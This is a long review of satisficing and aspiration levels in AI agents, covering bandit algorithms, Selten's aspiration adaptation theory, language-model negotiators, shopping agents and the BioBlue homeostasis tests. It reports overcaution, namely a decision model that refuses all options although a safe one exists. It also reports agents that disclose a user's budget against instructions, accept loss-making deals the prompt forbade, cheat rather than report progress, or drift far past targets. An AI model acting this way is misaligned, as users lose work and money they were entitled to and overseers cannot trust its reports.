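Many plans can meet a target, but usually only one plan, or a few nearly identical ones, will maximise a quantity. An agent with a target can therefore choose among plans for other reasons, such as safety. It might prefer actions that make the total less variable, or that resemble what people do in similar tasks. Dima and colleagues also suggest avoiding situations from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, so that a malfunction would do less damage.

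An agent that strictly maximises safety by such a measure becomes a strict optimiser again, with the target as a side condition. SatisfIA illustrates what can go wrong using an agent whose target is 14 apples within a week and which can harvest or eat up to six a day. Two simple measures are meant to keep the agent away from extremes. The first is the distance between its remaining target and the middle of the range it can still reach. The second is the distance between the day's change in its stock and the middle of the range possible that day.

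| What the agent minimises each day | Apples harvested, days 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Distance of the remaining target from the middle | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Distance of the day's change from the middle | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Both, using squared distances | 6, 4, 2, 1, then 1 or 0 a day until it has 14 |

All three agents harvest the maximum of six on at least one day. The first rushes and the second procrastinates, because each considers only the current step. Measures that account for later steps might do better, but any list of safety measures may leave out some danger, and an agent that optimises the list could run into that danger.

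Dima and colleagues therefore recommend using safety measures only to make some actions more likely than others. If g(a) is the danger score of action a, the agent picks among suitable actions with probability proportional to

e^(−β × g(a))

With β = 1, an action that scores one point lower is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. As with quantilizers, the hope is that a randomly chosen action is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way. But without a trusted base distribution, the aspiration-based agent has no limit on hidden harm, and its guarantee covers only the quantities in the aspiration set.

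SatisfIA also acknowledges that the agent might get another agent to maximise, much as a satisficer might build an optimiser, but leaves that problem for later.

### Learning to do well enough

An agent without a model of the world has to learn by trial which options are good enough. In a satisficing bandit problem, the options are slot-machine levers, and a lever is good enough if its average payoff is at least a threshold S.

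Researchers usually judge a bandit algorithm by its regret, the total amount by which the levers it pulled fall short of the best one. Satisficing regret measures the shortfall from the threshold instead. If μ(aₜ) is the average payoff of the lever pulled in round t, it is

Σ max(S − μ(aₜ), 0)

Suppose three levers have average rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the satisficing threshold S is 0.6. An agent pulls the first lever 100 times and the second 900 times. Its ordinary regret is 100 × 0.4 + 900 × 0.2 = 220, while its satisficing regret is 100 × 0.1 = 10. If it pulls the second lever another 1,000 times, its ordinary regret rises to 420 but its satisficing regret stays at 10. Switching to the third lever would not change its satisficing regret either, so this measure sets a minimum for average reward but no upper limit.

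Ordinary regret must keep growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, because the agent can never be certain that it has found the best lever. Satisficing regret can stop growing. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, achieved this for a wide range of problems with an algorithm called SELECT:

1. Run an ordinary learning algorithm for a while and pick one of the levers it pulled at random.
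2. Pull that lever a set number of times.
3. Keep pulling it for as long as a cautious estimate of its average stays at or above the threshold. Otherwise go back to step 1 and run the learning algorithm for longer.

The agent has to keep checking in step 3. If it settled permanently on one lever after a trial period, with a 1% chance of having picked one that falls 0.1 short, it would lose an average of 0.001 per round, or 1,000 over a million rounds.

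SELECT's average satisficing regret stays below a fixed limit however long the agent plays, if at least one lever is better than the threshold. The limit is higher when the best lever is only slightly better than the threshold. If no lever is good enough, SELECT has the same guarantee on ordinary regret as the learning algorithm it uses. Feng and colleagues suggest applications with natural targets, such as a cloud service that should answer 99% of requests on time, or a shop that wants to stay in stock 90% to 95% of the time.

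These guarantees assume that the levers never change. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026) proved in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* that a single change at an unknown time is generally enough to make satisficing regret grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. An agent that has settled on a lever must then distinguish a real decline from a run of bad luck. Regret grows slowly, roughly doubling between a thousand rounds and a million. It stays below a constant limit if one lever is always good enough and no good lever ever turns bad.

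A simpler rule comes from Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*. The agent pulls the lever with the highest value of

n × (E − R)

where n is how often it has pulled the lever, E is the lever's average payoff so far and R is the aspiration level. Suppose it has pulled one lever seven times for an average of 0.4, and another twice for an average of 0.6. If R is 0.7, the levers score −2.1 and −0.2, so the agent tries the less familiar one. If R is 0.3, they score 0.7 and 0.6, and it stays with the familiar lever even though the other has paid better. A dissatisfied agent takes chances and a satisfied one plays safe.

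Tamatsukuri and Takahashi showed that this agent eventually settles on a lever above its aspiration level, if there is one. *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* (Minami, Kono and Takahashi, 2021) extended the rule to choices that depend on features of the situation, such as which advertisement to show a particular user. This version explored less and ran faster than optimising algorithms.

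An agent never settles on an option if its aspiration level is out of reach. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, simulated agents choosing among eight levers that each gave a reward of either 1 or 0, and set the aspiration level at 1. An agent that kept this level continued exploring, and its ordinary regret rose linearly. One that lowered its level in response to the evidence had much less regret. This agrees with Simon's view that aspirations should fall after repeated failure, although the simulations covered only a few simple settings.

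### Which goal should give way?

When an agent has several goals and no option satisfies them all, it needs to know which one to relax. The German economist Reinhard Selten developed aspiration adaptation theory for this problem, beginning with a 1962 article with Heinz Sauermann. Each goal has a series of levels, and the decision maker aspires to one of them. An urgency order determines which goal's aspiration level to raise first. When no option is good enough, the decision maker lowers the aspiration level of the "retreat variable", which need not be the least urgent goal.

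The decision maker then follows three rules:

1. If no option meets every aspiration level, lower the retreat variable by one level.
2. If some option does, raise the most urgent goal that can go up a level and still leave an acceptable option.
3. When no goal can go up, stop and take an option that meets all the levels.

*Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer system under attack. On a scale from 0 to 4, an emergency fix scores 4 for speed and 1 for security, while isolating the machine first scores 2 for speed and 4 for security. Suppose the operator wants at least 3 on both, and security is more urgent. Neither option qualifies. If speed is the retreat variable, its required level drops to 2 and isolation becomes acceptable. The required level for security can then rise to 4, and the process stops. If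 security is the retreat variable, its required level drops to 1 and the emergency fix is chosen.

Programmers seem to find it natural to settle for a good enough result. Hegelich and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which Rosenfeld and Kraus examined 98 programs that computer science students wrote for two optimisation problems. None used the exact optimal solution. Judges found that about three quarters of the programs ranked their goals, stopped once a result was good enough and lowered their standards when necessary.

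In the original theory, the levels can keep falling until even a disastrous option becomes acceptable. Hegelich and colleagues therefore added "survival floors", minimum levels that the agent may never lower. If every option falls below a floor on at least one goal, the agent refuses them all. They built the floors into a model called bartleby-1.2, after Herman Melville's clerk who answers requests with "I would prefer not to". For example, the model should refuse if it can free disk space only by wiping a live database or cracking the system's passwords.

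The model, published in November 2026, is small (0.6 billion parameters) and takes about 30 milliseconds per decision. It grades each option on four goals, then compares the grades with the operator's aspiration levels, floors, urgency order and retreat variable. These settings can't influence the grades. Hegelich and colleagues compared it with a version of the same language model that received the settings as text in its prompt.

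| Test | bartleby-1.2 | Prompted baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Security Harness, all 352 cases | 82.95% | 78.12% |
| Frozen Vault, all 200 cases | 81.50% | 85.50% |
| Harness, after a change of priorities | 97.92% | 72.92% |
| Harness, after a change of floors | 50% | 25% |
| Vault, after a change of floors | 100% | 90% |

Overall, bartleby-1.2 got 17 more cases right on the first test set and eight fewer on the second. It handled cases with changed priorities very well on the Harness but got only half of them right on the Vault. Its total Vault score was only 51.50% until its makers fixed an error in which alphabetical sorting had matched the operator's settings to the wrong goals.

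The model also refuses too often. In one set of 80 cases, it rejected all the options 28.75% of the time although a safe one was available, but it never approved an unsafe one. A version that could refuse but had no operator settings wrongly refused 12.5% of the same cases. The floors are only as reliable as the model's grades, since a dangerous command graded as safe will pass.

Four of the five authors work at Evercursion, the company that built bartleby-1.2, and the fifth works at the insurer Allianz. They also designed both test sets. Given this and the mixed scores, the results are weak evidence that Selten's rules work better than telling a language model what matters most.

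### Thresholds for a language model's answers

Developers want a language model's answers to be helpful, harmless, truthful and concise, and these aims can conflict. A common approach is to score each quality separately and maximise a weighted sum. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes a method called SITAlign, which maximises one score and requires the others only to reach a threshold. If r₁ is helpfulness and r₂ is harmlessness, the program looks for a way of answering that gives the highest

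E[r₁] − (penalty for departing from the original model), subject to E[r₂] ≥ threshold

It does this by adjusting the probability of each next word or part of a word as the model writes, so the developer can change the threshold without retraining the model.

The argument for a threshold is based on a test in which a reward model scored answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4, as judge, rated more than 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 as harmless, so raising scores above −12 had little further benefit.

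With a harmlessness threshold of −12, SITAlign's win–tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% better than that of a leading method based on weighted sums. The win–tie rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 rated an answer at least as highly as one from a baseline model. When the threshold applied to humour instead, SITAlign's advantage in helpfulness was about 10%. The rival method scored higher on the qualities that had thresholds, as expected, because it keeps trying to improve them. Raising SITAlign's harmlessness threshold made its answers less helpful, and the gain in harmlessness soon levelled off.

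The threshold applies to an average, so it doesn't guarantee that each answer is acceptable. If half the answers scored −2 and half scored −22, they would average −12 and pass. SITAlign also estimates the future scores and how strongly to enforce the threshold, because calculating them exactly would take too long while the model is writing.

SITAlign satisfices on harmlessness but still optimises helpfulness. If the helpfulness score is a poor measure of actual helpfulness, only the penalty for departing from the original model and the thresholds on other qualities limit how far SITAlign optimises it. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether the method reduces the harm from optimising a flawed score too hard.

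## How do AI negotiators decide to accept an offer?

Hand-written negotiating programs accept an offer when it passes an explicit rule, and some of these rules allow a gap of 2% or 3%. Language-model agents usually have no such rule. They reach a deal in almost every negotiation, but the terms they accept depend heavily on the model, its instructions and the first price named.

### Rules in negotiating programs

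*Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2013) collects acceptance rules from the research literature and from a 2010 competition between negotiating programs. Each program privately scores every possible deal from 0 to 1. The two sides take turns making offers, and if they haven't agreed after three minutes, both score 0. In the table, u is a program's score for the other side's latest offer.

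| Rule | The program accepts when |
|---|---|
| Own next offer | u is at least the score of the offer it is about to make |
| Own last offer | u is at least the score of the offer it made last |
| Fixed threshold | u is at least a set level, such as 0.9 |
| Time limit | a set share of the time has passed, such as 92% |

The first rule was the most common. If a program is about to propose a deal worth 0.7 to itself, it does better by accepting an offer worth 0.75. The fixed threshold is an aspiration level in Simon's sense. A program that uses only the time limit accepts any offer after the set time.

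Several programs build in a tolerance by multiplying u before the comparison. IAMhaggler, which came fourth in the competition, multiplies it by 1.02. Suppose it is selling the $100 item and its score is proportional to the price. If its next move would be to ask for $100 again, it accepts any offer of at least $98.04, because 1.02 × 98.04 is just over 100. It would therefore accept $99.95, while a program with no multiplier would refuse and ask for $100. If IAMhaggler instead scored only the gain over an outside option of $70, its limit would be $99.42. The amount it will give up with the same 2% tolerance therefore depends on where the designer starts the scale.

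Comparing an offer with the program's own next offer works badly near the deadline, because if each program still demands more than the other will give, both end with nothing. Baarslag and colleagues designed combined rules, under which a program accepts an offer that beats its own next one but also accepts less when time is short. The program looks at the offers it received over a recent period as long as the time remaining and assumes that future offers will be similar.

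Suppose 1.8 seconds remain, and in the previous 1.8 seconds the other side has made offers worth 0.55, 0.61, 0.58 and now 0.60. One version of the rule accepts any offer above the average of these, 0.585, so it accepts the 0.60. A stricter version would wait for an offer that matches the best recent one, 0.61. Both versions adjust the aspiration level to what the program can still expect, much as the optimal price falls in Simon's house sale.

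To compare the rules, Baarslag and colleagues replaced the acceptance rules of three of the best programs from the competition with each rule in turn. These programs negotiated against all seven competitors, which were prevented from accepting offers so that the result would depend only on the rule being tested. The four settings ranged from a laptop sale with 27 possible deals to a grocery problem with 1,600. The combined rules did better than most of the simple ones. However, waiting did not lower anyone's score before the deadline, so the tests favoured patience more than they would have if delay had lowered scores.

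Programmers don't necessarily look for the best rule, even when they could calculate it. For *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, Rosenfeld and Kraus gave computer science students two weeks to write programs for two problems, with grades that depended on how well the programs did. One problem was to set a monopolist's price and quality, and the other was to buy a television. Television prices averaged 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, and each visit to a shop cost 15. The best rule is to buy as soon as a price is 789 or lower, which takes about seven visits on average.

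Hegelich and colleagues report that none of the students' programs used the exact optimum. Rosenfeld and Kraus point out that the students first had to turn a verbal description into mathematics and then do some difficult algebra. Neither task involved bargaining, but Rosenfeld and Kraus's later article, *Modeling agents based on aspiration adaptation theory*, adds two realistic negotiation problems. It recommends using Selten's theory of adjustable aspirations as the basis for programs that simulate people.

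### Nine language models

A language-model agent reads its instructions and the conversation so far, then either accepts the current offer or writes another. It can do this without being given an acceptance rule, so researchers have to infer one from what it does.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for $60 a unit. The two have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, or both get nothing. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (80 units on average) or low (40 on average). In most negotiations, each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by a percentage stated in the prompt.

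The main results come from 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. The "share of possible gain" is the two sides' total profit as a percentage of the most they could have made together, before any reduction for delay.

| Models | Agreed | Average rounds | Share of possible gain | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
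| Middle (GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B) | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Weakest (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| All nine | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 6.5% |
| Two strict optimisers, in theory | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | none |

The agents almost always reached a deal, but they took more than twice as long as strict optimisers would. In theory, a buyer who moves first makes an offer that the seller accepts at once. A seller who moves first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, and a low-demand buyer responds with a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second round. The AI sellers instead opened by proposing 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two levels of demand, which suited neither kind of buyer and prolonged the bargaining. Once Liang and Xu counted the cost of delay, the agents kept only 66.2%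 of the possible gain.

The stronger models took longer to agree and made better deals, so quick agreement was not a sign of skill. GPT-5.2 held out 0.43 rounds longer when selling to GPT-5-mini than GPT-5-mini did when selling to GPT-5.2, and it earned $931 compared with GPT-5-mini's $680. When Liang and Xu removed the cost of delay from the prompt, negotiations became longer, as Rubinstein's theory would suggest.

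Before counting delay, 63.4% of the lost gain came from contracts that were profitable for both sides but not the best available. Failed negotiations accounted for 24.4%, and contracts that lost one side money accounted for 12.2%. Liang and Xu describe the agents as often settling for "good-enough outcomes". The results are consistent with satisficing, but also with agents trying to find the best contract and miscalculating.

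The agents also divided the money more evenly than strict optimisers would. When the seller was much more patient than the buyer, the buyer should in theory have got about 13% of the gain, but the AI buyers got 40.2%. When the buyer was much more patient, the theoretical share was about 91%, but the AI buyers got 70.9%. In both cases the stronger side accepted far less than it could have held out for. People also tend towards even splits, though Liang and Xu had no human players for comparison.

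Even so, each company's models bargained differently. When a model bargained with its copy, the buyer got 40% of the gain on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu couldn't determine what in the models' training caused this. Someone who lets an agent bargain for them therefore doesn't choose how lenient it is, and may not know.

In Project Deal, a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic, agents running on its Claude models traded employees' real belongings without a person approving each step. According to Liang and Xu, the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. In Liang and Xu's own tests, more capable models also did better than weaker ones from the same company, but the pattern did not hold across companies. As sellers against the other companies' strongest models, Qwen3-Max kept 27.3% of the gain from the trade and Gemini-3-Pro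 kept 47.9%.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) also found that AI negotiators reach agreement easily. One model agreed in 29 of 30 free-form negotiations and another in 28. Both agreed every time when they had to follow a fixed format for offers and replies. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that models may concede too early because their training rewards agreeable answers, but their experiment didn't test this explanation.

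In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain over a price with a simulated opponent whose limits the researchers knew. The leading models closed nearly all the possible deals but differed in how much they gained from them. The test also includes cases in which no price suits both sides, so the right decision is to walk away.

### Accepting a loss

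The agents that accepted loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's experiment would have been better off refusing, so they were not showing tolerance. An agent that tolerates a shortfall takes slightly less than it asked for but is still better off than with no deal.

Suppose demand is low, averaging 40 units with a standard deviation of 10, and the buyer orders 40. Some units may go unsold, so the buyer can expect to sell about 36.01 of them at $60 each, for about $2,161. The units cost the seller $1,200 to make. Any payment between $1,200 and $2,161 therefore leaves both sides with an expected profit, and the midpoint is about $1,680.

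A buyer who wants to pay $1,680 but settles for $1,690 gives up $10 of an expected $481 profit, which is tolerable. A buyer who agrees to pay $2,200 can expect to lose $39, and would have lost nothing by walking away. This mistake is easy to make because a buyer who assumes that all 40 units will sell expects $2,400 in revenue and a $200 profit.

Of the 138 loss-making contracts, 109 had a buyer paying more than its expected revenue, and 29 had a seller accepting less than its costs. The prompt had told the agents to reject such offers. GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in loss-making contracts 36.2% of the time, and Qwen2.5-14B's did so 20.0% of the time. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the third model in the weakest group, the figure was only 2.9%. Unlike the other two, it can reason at length before answering, but it is also newer, so Liang and Xu can't be certain that reasoning made the difference.

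They recommend having ordinary software check the profit before a weak model can commit to a contract. The check would block only deals that are worse than no deal, so the agent could still be lenient. It also wouldn't make a bad bargainer good, since a contract that leaves the buyer one dollar of profit would pass.

### Budgets and opening prices

Some AI buying agents treat the user's budget as a target price rather than a limit. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a 2025 study by Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues in which agents bargained over 100 real products, including cars, electronics and property. The buyer's agent knew the user's budget and the retail price, and had instructions to get a good deal within that budget. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost.

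Agents with a high budget tended to accept as soon as the price fell within it. On average, their users paid about 10% more than users with low budgets for the same products, and many agents paid well over the retail price. Some agents also told the seller their budget when asked, despite instructions not to.

This is satisficing with the wrong aspiration level. A budget is the buyer's limit, just as the price at which Simon's house owner would be no worse off keeping the house is the seller's. If a buyer will pay up to $1,200 for a laptop that sells for $1,000, an agent that stops bargaining at $1,200 stays within budget but wastes at least $200. The user could give the agent a separate target price or a lower budget.

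Some buyers, especially weaker models with low budgets, made the opposite mistake and kept demanding reductions after the seller had named its lowest price, so the negotiation stalled. Weaker models also went over budget. GPT-3.5 and Qwen-7B did so in more than 10% of cases, and one agent with $500 to spend on a phone paid $900. Qwen2.5-7B never exceeded a high budget but exceeded low ones 20.2% of the time, so agents that were too easily satisfied when they had plenty of money could also be careless when they had little.

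*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of AI agents negotiate the sale of a car. The deal covered ten terms, including the price, colour, warranty and delivery date, and each agent had private weights for the importance of each term. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price depended strongly on the first price proposed and only weakly on the weight the buyer or the seller gave to price.

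AI negotiators seem to decide whether a price is acceptable by comparing it with the numbers already in the conversation, rather than by working out what the whole deal is worth to them. For example, a seller who badly needs the money should ask for a different price from one who cares more about a quick delivery, but agents with these two priorities are likely to end at similar prices if they start from the same figure.

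Telling an agent what the other side wanted didn't help it much. When only the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719, while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The sellers correctly identified what the buyers wanted, then agreed to it without asking for enough in return. Where the two sides preferred different models or interiors, sellers who accepted the buyer's choice got essentially the same price as sellers who didn't.

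Cosentino and colleagues also required agents to write down what they would give and what they wanted in exchange before each offer. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and made the deals they did reach no more efficient. The main experiments used one model, Qwen3-235B, so the size of these effects may differ for other models. The results are still a reason not to read every concession as tolerance, because these agents gave up things that were valuable under their own scoring, while a person who lets five cents go usually knows what it is worth.

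### Do they refuse like people?

Language-model agents appear to agree more readily than people do, according to a 2026 study by Kirshner and co-authors, cited by Liang and Xu, that compared the two. This led to more efficient results but could also make them less equal, because a side that puts reaching a deal first has less reason to refuse a poor share.

The ultimatum game gives a cleaner comparison because the responder can only accept or refuse. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had Google's small model Gemma-7B play both roles 100 times under each set of conditions. The total to be split ranged from 2 to 10 units, and offers had to be whole numbers.

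As a responder, Gemma accepted almost any positive offer. The lowest offer it accepted more than half the time was close to 1 unit. As a proposer, it was more generous than most people. When the prompt gave the players a gender, its average offers were between 46% and 48%, compared with about 40% for people.

Corazzini and colleagues fitted the Fehr–Schmidt model to these choices. They estimated α, the dislike of having less, at 0.454 (0.6 to 1.0 in people) and β, the dislike of having more, at 0.542 (0.2 to 0.3 in people). Gemma seemed to mind being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of the usual human pattern. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the formula for the lowest acceptable share implies that a responder with an α of 0.454 would refuse anything below about 24%, but this one accepts 1 unit out of 10.

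Other models refuse more often when their instructions give them a reason to. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,700 games with six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The prompt made each player greedy, fair or selfless. The players had up to five rounds to divide $10, so a refusal led to another offer except in the last round.

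| Proposer and responder | Games that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Both fair | 100% |
| Greedy proposer, selfless responder | 95% |
| Both greedy | 93.7% |

Two fair players nearly always agreed on an equal split in the first round. The other pairings often took several rounds, but most still reached a deal. These agreement rates can't be compared directly with human rejection rates, because in the usual game a refusal destroys the money at once. Yadav and colleagues also found that greedy and selfless agents behaved less extremely than their roles suggested, and suspect that training on human preferences moderates the models' behaviour.

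Inducing an emotion in a model can also change how often it refuses offers. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced different emotions in the model Qwen3-4B and then had it respond to offers. Like people, it rejected more unfair offers when "sad" or "disgusted". Without such prompting, models that reason before answering tended to choose the option with the highest expected gain in tests with gambles.

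Qwen3-4B was an exception. When asked to price an object, it gave a lower price for selling it than for buying it, whereas people usually want more for something they own. Tak and colleagues think the model's training to be helpful may make it avoid self-serving prices. An agent with that habit could lose a seller more than a few cents by setting the price too low before bargaining begins.

It is hard to tell how much of this behaviour comes from the models' own way of choosing and how much repeats their training text. The ultimatum game is one of the best-known experiments in economics, and text about it describes both the theoretical prediction and how people actually play. Gemma's near-equal offers resemble what people do and its acceptances match the theory, but it could have learned both from such text.

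The experiments with emotions suggest that models sometimes act out what the experimenter seems to expect. In one example from Tak and colleagues, a model calculated that a gamble had the higher expected value, then declined it because the user wanted it to show fear. Qwen3-4B never gambled when the prompt described even mild fear, a much stronger reaction than people have. When the researchers changed the model's internal activity directly instead of describing an emotion in the prompt, the effects were smaller and more like those in people, but less reliable.

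According to Albayaydh and Zhao, earlier studies found that language models reject low offers unless told to be purely rational, but the results depend on the model and the prompt. Gemma's results don't fit that pattern, so the evidence doesn't support the general claim that language models reject low offers as people do. Researchers could learn more by disguising the game, for example as a dispute over a shared delivery fee, and checking whether a model still makes the same choices.

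People may be less forgiving of an offer that falls slightly short when it comes from an AI agent than when it comes from the agent's owner. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) surveyed 2,658 people in Britain and the United States in two experiments. Participants considered it more appropriate to reject an ultimatum offer from a language model acting for someone than the same offer from a person. They considered it no less appropriate for a language model to reject an offer than for a person to do so. Niszczota and Antoniou also cite a 2025 experiment in which people set a higher minimum share when a language model made the offer.

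### The last few cents

None of these experiments with language models isolated the effect of a small final gap between two offers. In Corazzini and colleagues' game, the smallest step below an equal split of 10 units was a whole unit, or a tenth of the total. Liang and Xu varied patience, demand and who moved first, but did not control the final gap. An agent that accepts 10% of a pot may well accept $99.95 for a $100 item, but the two decisions differ because a refusal ends the ultimatum game, whereas a seller can ask for the missing five cents and may get them.

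A direct test would make the same agent the seller many times, varying the buyer's last offer, from $99.99 down to perhaps $90, and the chance that the buyer could still pay in full. A strict optimiser would risk losing the sale only if that chance were high enough. An agent with a fixed tolerance would accept the same gap whatever the chance. An agent that had learned from people might give more weight to whether the buyer really had no more money with him.

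## Do language-model agents stop when they have enough?

Language-model agents sometimes settle for the first option they find and sometimes continue long after they have enough. Some also cheat when they can't reach the required result honestly, instead of reporting how far they got.

### Buying from whoever answers first

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which shopping agents buy from agents that represent businesses. A customer might want a plate of flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The shopping agent searches a directory, messages restaurants about their menus, prices and amenities, receives proposals and pays for one. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 and 300. In parallel tests, the customers hired contractors instead. The models included GPT-4o,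 GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models.

The instructions called for optimising. Each agent had to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price, and its score for an order was

U = V × F − P

Here P is the price, V is what the order is worth to the customer, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 on average, V is $40, and a suitable restaurant charging $18 gives the customer $40 − $18 = $22 of benefit. A restaurant that charges the same but lacks the outdoor seating she requires gives her −$18, because she pays $18 for an order that is worth nothing to her.

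In a study by Bansal and colleagues, language-model agents bought from the first business to send a proposal 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely from the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. The researchers put the advantage of answering first at 10- to 30-fold, but it was smallest, at 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors and chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

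They conclude that the agents were "satisficing with the first acceptable offer" and that businesses would gain more from replying quickly than from improving what they sell. But they don't report how the competing proposals differed in quality. In a companion test of whether agents favour businesses at the top of a search list, the three businesses were identical. If the proposals were equally good too, the customer lost nothing by taking the first, and the result doesn't show that a fast seller would beat a better one.

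An agent can also ask about prices and amenities before any restaurant makes a proposal. If it compares restaurants at that stage, the first proposal may come from one it has already chosen.

An agent with a simple order bias takes the first proposal whether or not it meets any standard. Researchers could tell it apart from a satisficer by making the first proposal fail a requirement, for example by leaving out one of the dishes. A satisficer would turn that proposal down and wait for another.

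When the search gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the best possible total benefit and did better than a random choice among businesses that met every requirement. An agent that took the first suitable offer and ignored the price should have done only as well as that random choice, unless the fastest businesses or the three best matches were also cheap. These two models therefore probably compared prices to some extent.

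Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. In the larger restaurant market, the total benefit to customers fell when the search returned 100 results instead of three:

| Model | Fall in customers' total benefit |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.4% |

A strict optimiser can't lose from a longer list if reading it is free, because it can ignore the extra entries. A satisficer with a clear standard might pay somewhat more than necessary, but slightly higher prices can't easily explain a fall of 65%. Suppose every suitable order costs $20 and brings $20 of benefit. If one order in three fails a requirement, the average benefit is

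(20 + 20 − 20) / 3 = 6.67

which is a fall of two thirds. Failed orders, or customers who never got an order at all, are therefore a more likely cause than overpaying. In those cases the agent did not find an option that met the standard, so "satisficing" is a generous description of what it did.

Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on a long list. Gemini-2.5-Flash messaged all of them, but this didn't improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that messaging many unsuitable businesses fills the agent's context with irrelevant text and makes early proposals more likely to be poor. An agent that favours early proposals then accepts a poor one.

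By the theory of optimal search, a program should usually be choosier than a human shopper, because sending one more message takes it little time or money. A marketplace could help by holding back proposals and delivering several at once. That might work with the stronger models, since GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash chose almost evenly among identical businesses regardless of their position in the search list. But the small model Qwen3-4B favoured the last business listed, picking it 57.1% of the time among three restaurants and 66.7% among three contractors.

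Another small model, Qwen3-14b, had trouble stopping at the right moment. The researchers read through seven of its trials and found that it sometimes ended a task without buying anything and sometimes kept buying with no apparent criterion.

### Drifting away from a target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can keep a quantity at the right level over many steps. Its tasks draw on biology and economics. For example, an animal needs a certain amount of water and is worse off with much more, a pattern biologists call homeostasis. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini played each of four text-only games ten times, for 100 steps each time. At every step, the model saw the full history of its actions and rewards and replied with one or two whole numbers.

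| Task | What the model had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable resource | Harvest potatoes steadily and leave enough to regrow | GPT-4o mini took too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much |
| One level | Keep one quantity near its target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two levels | Keep two independent quantities near their targets | Both models sometimes pushed one far above its target |
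| Two growing totals | Divide up to ten units a step between two totals, with diminishing returns | Both models tended to feed one total and neglect the other |

In the tasks with one and two levels, a level could be up to 10 above or below its target without penalty, and the prompt mentioned that such a range existed. Outside the range, the model lost 10 points for each unit of deviation. It gained only one point for each unit it consumed. Consuming raised the level, and random changes lowered it slightly on average, so after an overshoot the model had to wait for the level to fall.

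In one run with two levels, GPT-4o mini kept both in range for about 40 steps. It then began adding to the second level unnecessarily, and by step 100 that level was 227 above its target. In another run, it began increasing the amount it added by five units nearly every time (15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and so on). At step 99 it added 325 units, which earned 325 points but left the level 10,984 above the target, for a penalty of 109,840 points on that step.

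Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved similarly in one game with two growing totals. It divided its ten units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it gave all ten to the first total. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154, having started with 110 and 120. The reward for each total grew with its logarithm (to base 1.01), so the whole run earned

log(1,076/110) + log(154/120) ≈ 254

An even split would have brought both totals to 615 and earned about 337. The run also incurred a penalty for imbalance at every step, which by the last step had reached 460 points, more than the run had earned from harvesting altogether.

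Pihlakas and Kuriakose read the logs, marked recurring patterns and published examples along with the raw data. Some runs went well throughout, and in many others the model behaved sensibly for tens of steps before it drifted. They don't give overall failure rates, so the examples show that the failures happen, but not how often.

They offer four possible explanations:

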